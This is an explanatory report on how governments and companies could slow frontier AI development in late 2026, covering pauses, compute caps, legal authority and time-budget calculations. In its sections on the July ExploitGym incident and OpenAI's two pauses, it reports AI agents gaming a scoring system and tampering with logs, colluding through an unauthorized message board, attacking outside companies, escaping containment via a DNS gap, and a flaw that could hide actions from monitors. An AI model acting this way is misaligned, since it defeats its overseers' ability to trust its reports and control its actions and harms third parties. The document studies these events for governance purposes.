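# Slowing AI development after a late start

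## What it means to start late

Slowing AI development means deliberately reducing how fast the most capable AI systems improve, usually so that safety research, security and law have time to catch up. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training the largest models, but companies did not pause. A government that decided to slow AI now, in late 2026, would be starting late because the strongest models already do a good part of the work of building their successors, data centers hold very large numbers of AI chips, and copies of some capable models have been posted online or stolen.

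A government that decided to slow AI development would have several measures to choose from. A pause temporarily stops the training or improvement of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, whether or not they have been released. A training cap, which is milder, limits the computation that may go into any one model. Governments could also limit the share of computing power that a company uses to make models more capable (an allocation limit), or require a review before anyone uses a new model inside the company or releases it to the public (a deployment gate). All of these measures take time to set up, and AI keeps improving in the meantime.

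### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. At the start of training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. The developer's software feeds the network text, has it predict what comes next, and slightly adjusts each weight toward a value that would have improved the prediction. Repeating this over trillions of words takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialized chips.

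In post-training, the next stage, staff train the model further on worked examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and it has driven much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics. Inference is running the finished model, whether for a customer or for the company's own researchers.

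AI development uses computing power, or compute, which engineers count in operations (FLOP) or hours of chip time. Chips differ, so analysts often convert a stock of them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Companies also use compute for research, because they test ideas in many smaller experiments before committing to a large run.

Two features of this process make it harder to slow development after a late start. First, the same chips can serve customers one week and train a new model the next, so no one can tell from a count of chips how their owner is using them. Second, the weights are a file, so anyone with a copy can run and modify the model without repeating the training. This is why open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, are so hard to recall. Even without the weights, rivals with paid access to a model can copy part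 of its ability by training their own model on its outputs, a technique called distillation.

### Automated AI research as the threshold

Most slowdown proposals focus on the point at which AI can do most AI research itself, including designing, training and testing the next systems. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that forecasters usually split this work into two abilities, software engineering and research taste. Software engineering here means writing code for experiments and training runs, and research taste means judging which experiments are worth trying.

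This level matters because of a feedback loop in which a more capable model does more research, which speeds up progress and yields a still more capable model. If the loop is strong enough, jumps in ability that now come a few times a year might come every week or even every day, and IFP worries that defenses against new cyber or biological capabilities would then arrive too late. It also expects people to understand less of what their systems are doing as AI takes over the work. The loop can run inside one company without a public release, and that company's internal models could pull far ahead of anything outsiders have seen.

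Companies are aiming to automate research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, reports that the company has, by its own measurements, built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Its staff still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

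### The situation in late 2026

The best-known measure of progress toward the threshold is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR hires professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can work unattended, and that the human comparison is a newcomer to a project, not someone who has worked on it for years. The horizon is also an average. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

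In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. A little earlier, IFP was still using a doubling time of roughly seven months. The estimated doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those human times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

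In July 2026 an accident turned the slowdown from a topic for researchers into a political one. OpenAI was testing agents, AI models that act on their own over many steps, on a set of hacking exercises named ExploitGym. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, the agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it, partly by tampering with logs. Between July 7 and 13 about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be sealed off from one another helped each other through an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported more than 70,000 messages on the board. Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, was another victim, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's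 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The damage was small, and OpenAI paused some of its training in response.

A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints it in full. The signers wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In the first days, the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, by a rough tally against LinkedIn headcounts. The total later passed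 1,300. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, and both companies endorsed the letter.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for companies to start slowing the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities immediately. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and that a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, moves on to coordination among companies in democracies, and ends with an attempt to bring in authoritarian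 governments. He wants training to continue, with companies taking enough time to align and safeguard each model and outsiders confirming that they have.

### Whether late time is worth more than early time

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, writes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that safe development depends on three things. Safety progress is the ability to build the next level of AI safely, risk evaluation is the ability to tell how dangerous that level will be, and capability restraint is the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Starting late affects each of them differently.

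Starting late helps with safety progress. Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because no one could answer "what would you do with the extra time?" That year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so researchers could learn little from them about the failures that matter. Today's models cheat on tests and break out of their enclosures, and researchers can study how this behavior develops. Amodei believes that spending even an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels would greatly reduce the risk. Carlsmith adds that AI systems can now do some of the safety research, so a month of delay produces more research than it would with human work alone.

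The blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that an ordinary pause does not maximize the time available in the critical range of capabilities. He prefers restrictions on research compute that adjust as capabilities grow, combined with a tax on deployment. On this view, a year of delay at the 2023 level of capabilities would have been nearly wasted.

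The value of this advantage depends on whether lessons from present models apply to stronger ones. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI, doubts that they do. In comments on the July letter that Mowshowitz reproduced, Soares called human security measures futile once AI begins improving itself in earnest, and asked how stronger oversight was supposed to solve the problem. One of the letter's signers, a Google DeepMind employee, conceded part of this, saying that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Amodei has the stronger argument about 2023, since it is hard to see how anyone could have studied swarms of deceptive agents before they existed. But his argument shows only that extra time is more useful now than it was then, not that a year or two is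 enough.

Restraining AI capabilities gets harder with every month of delay. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team make this point about their own proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a halt, led by the United States and China, that would limit training runs and ban research toward superintelligence. They judge that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it right away, but that advances in AI or in the methods of developing it could weaken the agreement.

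Carlsmith explains that inspectors can find large stocks of chips far more easily than they can find new ideas, so methods keep improving even where chips are under control. Better methods need less compute for the same result, which means any compute that escapes the rules can do more. Suppose, for illustration, that a hidden stock of chips is eight times too small to train a dangerous model today, and that better methods halve the necessary compute every year. After three years, the hidden stock is big enough to train one. Every year of delay before the rules begin uses up part of that margin, and chips that change hands in the meantime shrink it further.

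Restraint also becomes more expensive with delay. Axios estimated in the summer of 2026 that about 40% of the stock market depended on expectations about AI, a far larger share than when the first pause letter came out. Restraint has other risks too. Carlsmith worries that international schemes could concentrate power, give authoritarian regimes an advantage, or provoke a backlash that leaves no restraints in place. Progress that accumulates during a slowdown may also arrive all at once afterwards, which would be especially hard on a society that had not used the time to adapt.

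A month of delay is worth more now than in 2023 but is also harder to get, so MIRI's argument and Amodei's are compatible. Carlsmith's answer is to "build the brakes" early, whatever one thinks about using them, and the July letter asks for much the same.

### How near the threshold is

Risk evaluation is the remaining item on Carlsmith's list, and a late start provides more data for it but doesn't settle disagreements. The strongest sign that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which ran from August to October 2026. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's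 models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI might account for about 80% of the acceleration. METR had no decisive evidence for that share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

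Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress with its own benchmarks, had found no recent speedup in capability growth as of August 2026, according to IFP. Its earlier analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, did find a speedup, but dated it to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 and cautioned that it might apply only where answers are easy to check. The August finding and METR's later one may both be right. METR had access to internal data from one company, Anthropic, and acknowledged that Anthropic's comparatively slow growth in earlier years could have inflated the estimate. In internal data, a company catching up with its rivals would look much like one that was accelerating. METR's result is newer and draws on better access, so it deserves more weight as evidence about Anthropic, but it is weaker evidence about the industry.

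Figures on everyday research work are less dramatic than benchmark results. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on its inference systems (Udinmwen 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Naam (2026) compared such internal data with extrapolations from METR's chart. He calculated that, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and it compares AI with human newcomers. Naam also observed that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied, which is more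 troubling for the forecasters.

Models are also weak at judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. This bears on research taste, the half of the job that software skill does not supply. But IFP cites an open-ended AI safety project on which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time.

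The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan raise a broader doubt in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast AI affects the world will depend on how fast people and organizations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. Their argument is a good reason to expect hospitals and ministries to adopt AI slowly. It applies less to an AI company, where the people who use the research tools also build them and face few obstacles to adopting a better model.

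That last distinction matters for what a slowdown is supposed to prevent. In *Updates from METR report*, the AI forecasting researcher Davidson (2026) separates how soon AI will automate its own research from whether progress will then keep accelerating. He takes METR's report as strong evidence for early automation but only moderate evidence for runaway acceleration. He reasons that a doubling of speed without a shortage of compute for experiments rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but that a shortage could still slow progress later.

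Estimates of when AI will be able to take over AI research vary widely. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, now considers it likely that AI able to replace the best human researchers will arrive in 2027. OpenAI's target is March 2028. In a simple METR model cited by IFP, AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. People planning a slowdown can't treat any of these dates as settled, but they can work out how much depends on them.

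### A time budget

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose the threshold is T months away at full speed. A measure has a lead time of L months, the time between the decision and the first effect, and during those months progress continues at full speed. That leaves T − L months' worth of progress. If the measure then holds progress to a fraction r of full speed, covering the rest takes (T − L)/r months instead of T − L. The time gained is the difference:

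time gained = (T − L)(1/r − 1)

If a threshold is 12 months away and a measure halves the speed of development (r = 0.5), the measure gains 9 months with a lead time of 3 months and 3 months with a lead time of 9. With a lead time of 12 months it gains nothing, because development has already reached the threshold. Each month cut from the lead time adds one month of delay at half speed and three months at quarter speed, so a strict measure loses more from a slow start than a mild one does. The formula does not apply to a complete stop, where r is zero. The time gained is then however long the stop holds, provided that it begins before the threshold.

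METR's figures suggest that a realistic r might be about 0.6. If Anthropic is moving at twice its earlier pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, removing AI from the research would cut the pace from 2 to 1.2, which is 0.6 of the current pace. With 12 months to go and a lead time of 3 months, that would gain 6 months. The speedup and AI's share of it are both shaky figures, so the result is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

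A late start matters much less if the doubters' later dates are right. With the threshold 60 months away and speed halved, a slowdown with a lead time of 9 months still gains 51 months, compared with 57 for a lead time of 3. A government that believed the late dates could spend most of a year drafting good rules and lose little of the benefit, but it would lose most of the benefit if the early dates were right.

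The calculation so far assumes steady progress. If the pace instead doubles over a year, roughly what METR estimated for Anthropic, work that would take 12 months at today's pace takes only about 9. T is then smaller than it looks, and any lead time uses up a larger part of it. If AI's own research work causes the acceleration, a measure that halves progress also delays the feedback, and the formula still holds with the shorter T. If the cause is something the measure doesn't affect, such as new chips coming online every month, the pace keeps climbing even while the measure halves it, and the gain shrinks further.

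| Lead time | Months gained, steady progress | Months gained, AI research drives the acceleration | Months gained, outside causes drive the acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| 6 months | 6 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 9 months | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 12 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Illustration: 12 months of work remaining at today's pace, speed halved once the measure takes effect, and in the last two columns an underlying pace that doubles every 12 months.*

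With a lead time of 9 months, acceleration, whatever its cause, eliminates nearly all of the gain. A planner who estimates the distance to the threshold from last year's pace will expect to have three months to spare but will have only a few days.

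## Stopping frontier training at once

Stopping a training run takes less preparation than any other way of slowing AI development. Training software saves the weights at regular intervals, so staff can end a run, keep nearly all of its progress and resume it weeks later. It is harder to decide which runs must stop and to convince outsiders that they have stopped.

An order to stop training has to come from someone with authority over the chips, either the company that uses them or a government that can compel the company. If the order covered only the largest training run, the company could use the freed chips for post-training, small experiments and AI agents that write research code, all of which help improve the next model. The company can keep serving customers, because ordinary inference doesn't change the weights. Safety research is a harder case, because it uses the same chips and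 often the same methods as capabilities work.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) design a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs and argue that it needs clear rules, enforcement and verification together. Companies ignore a rule that no one enforces, they may hide violations if no one inspects them, and inspectors don't know what to look for without a clear rule. Part of the design relies on chips with built-in limits, which they concede are not ready. A government that wanted to stop training now would therefore depend mostly on people and on the companies' own software.

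### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training twice in 2026, which is the best evidence so far of how a pause works in practice. Nobody outside the company had to approve either decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI also commits to safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability, whether or not it plans to release the model. Other companies have made similar promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as one of the elements these policies share. The weakness is that the people who decide whether to pause also bear the commercial cost.

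OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the first pause to the July attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might be at the Critical level for hacking. Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running any job that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then went through the remaining jobs one at a time. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. After that, smaller training runs and evaluations continued, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold.

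OpenAI used the time to isolate its research jobs more strictly from the internet and each other and to extend its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause a job if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of the most serious kind of alert. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute of the jobs it covers, which is itself a small slowdown. The investigators also read the model's written reasoning, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cautions that such reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals.

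Anthropic did not pause training as well, arguing that its safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might call for a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But by late September, Anthropic had admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports.

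The second pause followed a smaller incident. On September 20 an OpenAI research model was practicing search tasks on what its developers believed was only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, TechSpot reports, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

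This time the stop was much wider. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's incident report, which says that OpenAI first ended the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It is unclear how much later. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates the decision to Friday, September 25. But Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) quotes an OpenAI safety lead who wrote that inference for these models "remains stopped", which suggests that it had already been off for a while. The wider pause therefore came between a few hours and five days after OpenAI ended the affected run.

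Before restarting, OpenAI had to confirm that the gap was closed and attack its own systems again to look for others. It cut the training environment off from the live internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. Training resumed on October 1, but not for the model that had escaped. OpenAI planned to start a fresh run instead.

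A few days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. A safety case, common in aviation and nuclear power, is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI says it is working toward a full safety case, so the September conditions were closer to a list of fixes than to a finding that the models were safe.

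Outsiders could verify very little of this. Kahn dates the first pause to late July, so it was over by the time OpenAI announced it on August 18. OpenAI did not disclose the October 1 restart until October 23. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to Reuters, OpenAI told them that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. An inspector who relied on the company's logs to confirm a pause would have the same problem.

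OpenAI now has a faster way to stop its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that is connected to every research job in which a model produces output, and that halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself fails. Halting output stops reinforcement learning too, because the model learns from its own attempts at a task. The description doesn't cover pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses existing text rather than the model's output. Under the August rules, the alert may take 30 minutes and the staff's review another 30, so a model could misbehave for about an hour before anyone decides to stop it and the 35 seconds begin.

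The two pauses slowed AI development only slightly. Even if they had stopped all of OpenAI's progress, they would have delayed the company by about 25 days, and Anthropic kept training. OpenAI paused mainly to repair its containment, and a few weeks can be enough for that. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

### Using all compute to serve customers

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written a week after the July letter, describes how a government could stop training at every frontier company. Each company could use its compute only for inference for outside customers and would have to leave any unsold compute idle. It would have no chips for training or testing new models, or for running AI agents on its own research, but it could keep earning money from its existing models.

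The rule is attractive because an auditor only has to check whether an outside customer is using the chips, and never has to judge whether an experiment serves safety or capabilities. Its drawback is that it also stops safety research that needs compute. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt this research, but concedes that doing so would bring back the difficulty of telling the two kinds of research apart.

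A company could try to cheat by having a customer buy inference, use the model to generate training data or attempt thousands of practice tasks, and send the graded results back. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on any data they retain from serving customers. It thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to enforce the rule if penalties were harsh, but it would prefer auditors with the same access as a privileged employee.

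Some progress would continue even if every company obeyed. A company that saw the stop coming could use its models to stockpile training data beforehand. During the stop, human engineers could keep making inference more efficient. If they doubled the output of each chip, the first reinforcement learning run afterwards could make twice as many attempts on the same hardware. The stored data and more efficient inference would both add to the rebound. Rivals could also keep distilling the models on sale, though they would have no newer ones to copy.

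The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could require something like this today, with little time for setup. No government has tried. OpenAI's September pause came closest, but it covered only OpenAI's most capable models.

A US-only stop could not last indefinitely. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by roughly four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American methods. An international stop could last longer but would be harder to start. Without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time, because neither could trust the other's account of how it was using them.

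### Who could order a stop in the United States

The quickest federal route would probably be the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president set priorities among companies' contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. The AI Futures Project mentions it as a way to control the supply of compute. The government used the allocation power during the Korean War to ration steel, copper and aluminum. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the act's information-gathering power to make developers report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. No president has used the act to stop a training run. Directing new chips to other buyers would be fairly close to its past use, but forbidding a company to train on chips it already owns would stretch the act's authority, and the company could sue immediately.

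Courts can quickly block an emergency order that lacks clear legal authority. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 without authority from Congress, a judge blocked the seizure within three weeks and the Supreme Court ruled against it in less than two months. Unless it rested on a clear law, an emergency order to stop training might likewise take effect in days and be blocked within weeks. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the usual basis for sanctions, is a poor fit because it deals with threats from abroad and with foreign property and transactions.

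Congress could settle the question with a new law. The AI Futures Project thinks creating an agency that can compel audits may require one. Congress can act quickly in a crisis. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. But in 2026, after OpenAI's second pause, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. OpenAI favors a mix of joint action by the companies and government intervention, but its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, only promises concrete proposals on pacing "soon".

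A state attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, and a judge who sees imminent harm can issue a temporary order within days. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. The case tests whether a state can hold a developer liable, but no court has yet ordered a frontier company to stop training. A suit also applies only to the companies it names, and a judge would need evidence about each one.

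OpenAI has shown that one company can pause alone, but a joint pause raises antitrust problems. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company is free to slow down for its own reasons, but exchanging promises with a rival to slow down may be illegal.

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on September 18, 2026. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they allege that the companies reached an illegal agreement to slow down, largely on September 12, when the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown. They argue that slower progress makes a paid subscription worth less. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and Associated Press' *Lawsuit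 claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei had written that coordination would need an antitrust waiver, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs now use both remarks. Their case may well fail, since publicly praising an essay falls short of agreeing to do anything. An actual pact to stop training would be much more vulnerable to an antitrust challenge, and good intentions might not protect it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would endanger public safety.

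The Defense Production Act may protect a joint pause from antitrust claims. It gives companies a defense against such claims for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors in the interest of national defense, but it is unclear whether an agreement to produce less of something would qualify. The government used this provision in the COVID-19 pandemic to let competitors coordinate medical supplies, and that agreement took effect in August 2020, about five months after the national emergency began. If a joint pause took as long to arrange, it would lose the main advantage of a pause, which is that it can start at once.

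### A full stop or a gradual slowdown

Many people who want AI to develop more slowly would rather not stop it. They argue that alignment researchers may need more capable models to make further progress, so a long stop could stall their work. They also doubt that anyone would know when to end it. One proposal would instead slow development so that the amount of progress made in 2025 would take five to ten years, and keep that pace until superintelligence arrives. That would give people time to retrain and legislatures time to respond, and no one would have to pick a date for lifting the restrictions.

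Defenders of a stop answer that most of these problems apply to a slowdown too. A government that lets capabilities rise slowly still has to judge whether the next step is safe, and choosing the right speed is no easier than choosing the right date. If alignment research does stall for lack of better models, the government can end the stop and allow slow growth. A stop is also easier to enforce, because any frontier training run is a violation and inspectors don't need to measure how fast development is going.

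OpenAI's experience supports this last point only in part. Its September stop was broad, yet the company still had to define which models were the "most capable" and what counted as tool use. The first pause had so many exceptions that an outside inspector would have struggled to say what it prohibited. The all-inference rule is much clearer. September was an easy case for deciding when to resume, because engineers can test whether a gap in a network is closed. They have no comparable test for whether a model will remain aligned as it becomes more capable.

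The choice between a stop and a slowdown also depends on how long the rule can last. A rule that holds progress to a fraction r of full speed gains 1 − r months for each month in force, so gaining 9 months takes 18 months at half speed but only 9 months of a complete stop. If political support is likely to fade within a year, the stop is the better choice. If support is durable, the case for a slowdown is stronger, because a slowdown spreads the extra time over increasingly capable models.

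The two approaches can also be used in sequence. The AI Futures Project treats the all-inference rule as a stopgap until partial limits let training resume under supervision. Another version alternates between them, halting progress until researchers understand the current models, allowing one step up, and halting again. In either case, someone has to write the next rules during the stop. If the rules are not ready when it ends, the companies go back to full speed with their stored data. On the AI Futures Project's estimate of China's progress, a US government acting alone would have about a year to write them.

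## Caps on the size of training runs

A government that wanted to let some training resume after a stop could replace the stop with a cap on the number of operations in each training run. The rule itself needs little preparation, because choosing the number takes a day at most and companies already know roughly how large their runs are. Its weakness is that better methods get more capability from the same number of operations every year.

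### Why regulators count operations

To find the size of a run, an engineer multiplies the number of chips by their speed, by the share of that speed the software achieves, and by the running time. Ten thousand H100s working at half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic take about 28 hours to perform 10²⁴ operations. Companies have to do this calculation before a large run anyway, because they need to reserve the chips.

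*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, explains the appeal of this measure. Training a model requires compute, and a regulator can estimate the amount before a run and check it afterwards. Large runs cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small companies. Regulators would prefer to limit capability directly, but Scher and colleagues point out that no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

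Existing laws use the number of operations in a training run to decide who has extra duties. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites the European Union's AI Act, which places additional requirements on general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53, which uses 10²⁶ in deciding which companies must meet transparency rules. Neither law limits the size of training runs. The law journal article recommends using thresholds this way because training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. If a reporting threshold is set badly, it creates some unnecessary paperwork or misses some models. A badly set ban is worse because it can block harmless work or permit a dangerous model.

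### A ban line below existing models

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have written the most detailed draft of a cap, as part of their proposed US-Chinese halt. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the data center would both have to approve the run in writing, and the agreement's technical body could halt it if the model showed worrying abilities. Smaller runs would need no permission. The technical body could exempt safe uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

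Many existing models exceed the ban threshold of 10²⁴ training operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had crossed the threshold, and the largest training runs that year exceeded it by a factor of 10 to 100.

Scher and colleagues set the line this low because no one knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high is much worse than setting it too low. They also wanted a buffer, since they expected better algorithms to make a 10²⁴ model more capable by the time an agreement took effect.

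The draft would allow people to keep using existing models, including those whose weights are public, but would limit any further training of them to 10²³ operations. Governments can't stop people from running a file they have already downloaded, but substantially modifying a large model takes enough chips that inspectors might notice.

Such a low cap would at first have nearly the same effect as stopping frontier development completely. Any new model that complied would be weaker than the ones already on sale until better methods made up the difference.

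### How fast a cap erodes

Researchers combine hardware and methods in a quantity called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled, and a run of unchanged size has three times the effective compute. A cap fixes the physical part only. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, the effective compute under a fixed cap grows tenfold in

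years to a tenfold increase = log 10 / log g

If efficiency triples every year, that takes about 2.1 years. A cap of 10²⁴ would then permit what 10²⁵ operations permit today.

The speed of erosion depends heavily on g, and published estimates of it differ widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates and also arrives at about 2.5, though mainly for the compute needed to run a model. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10 times a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval from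 2 to 50. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares models' training compute with their benchmark scores and finds that the compute needed for a given score may halve every two months.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time until a fixed cap permits 10 times the effective compute | Time until it permits 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
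| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10× | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| 60× | 7 months | 13 months |

*Illustration: constant efficiency growth. The last column is roughly the time a 10²⁴ cap would need to catch up with a model trained on 10²⁶ operations.*

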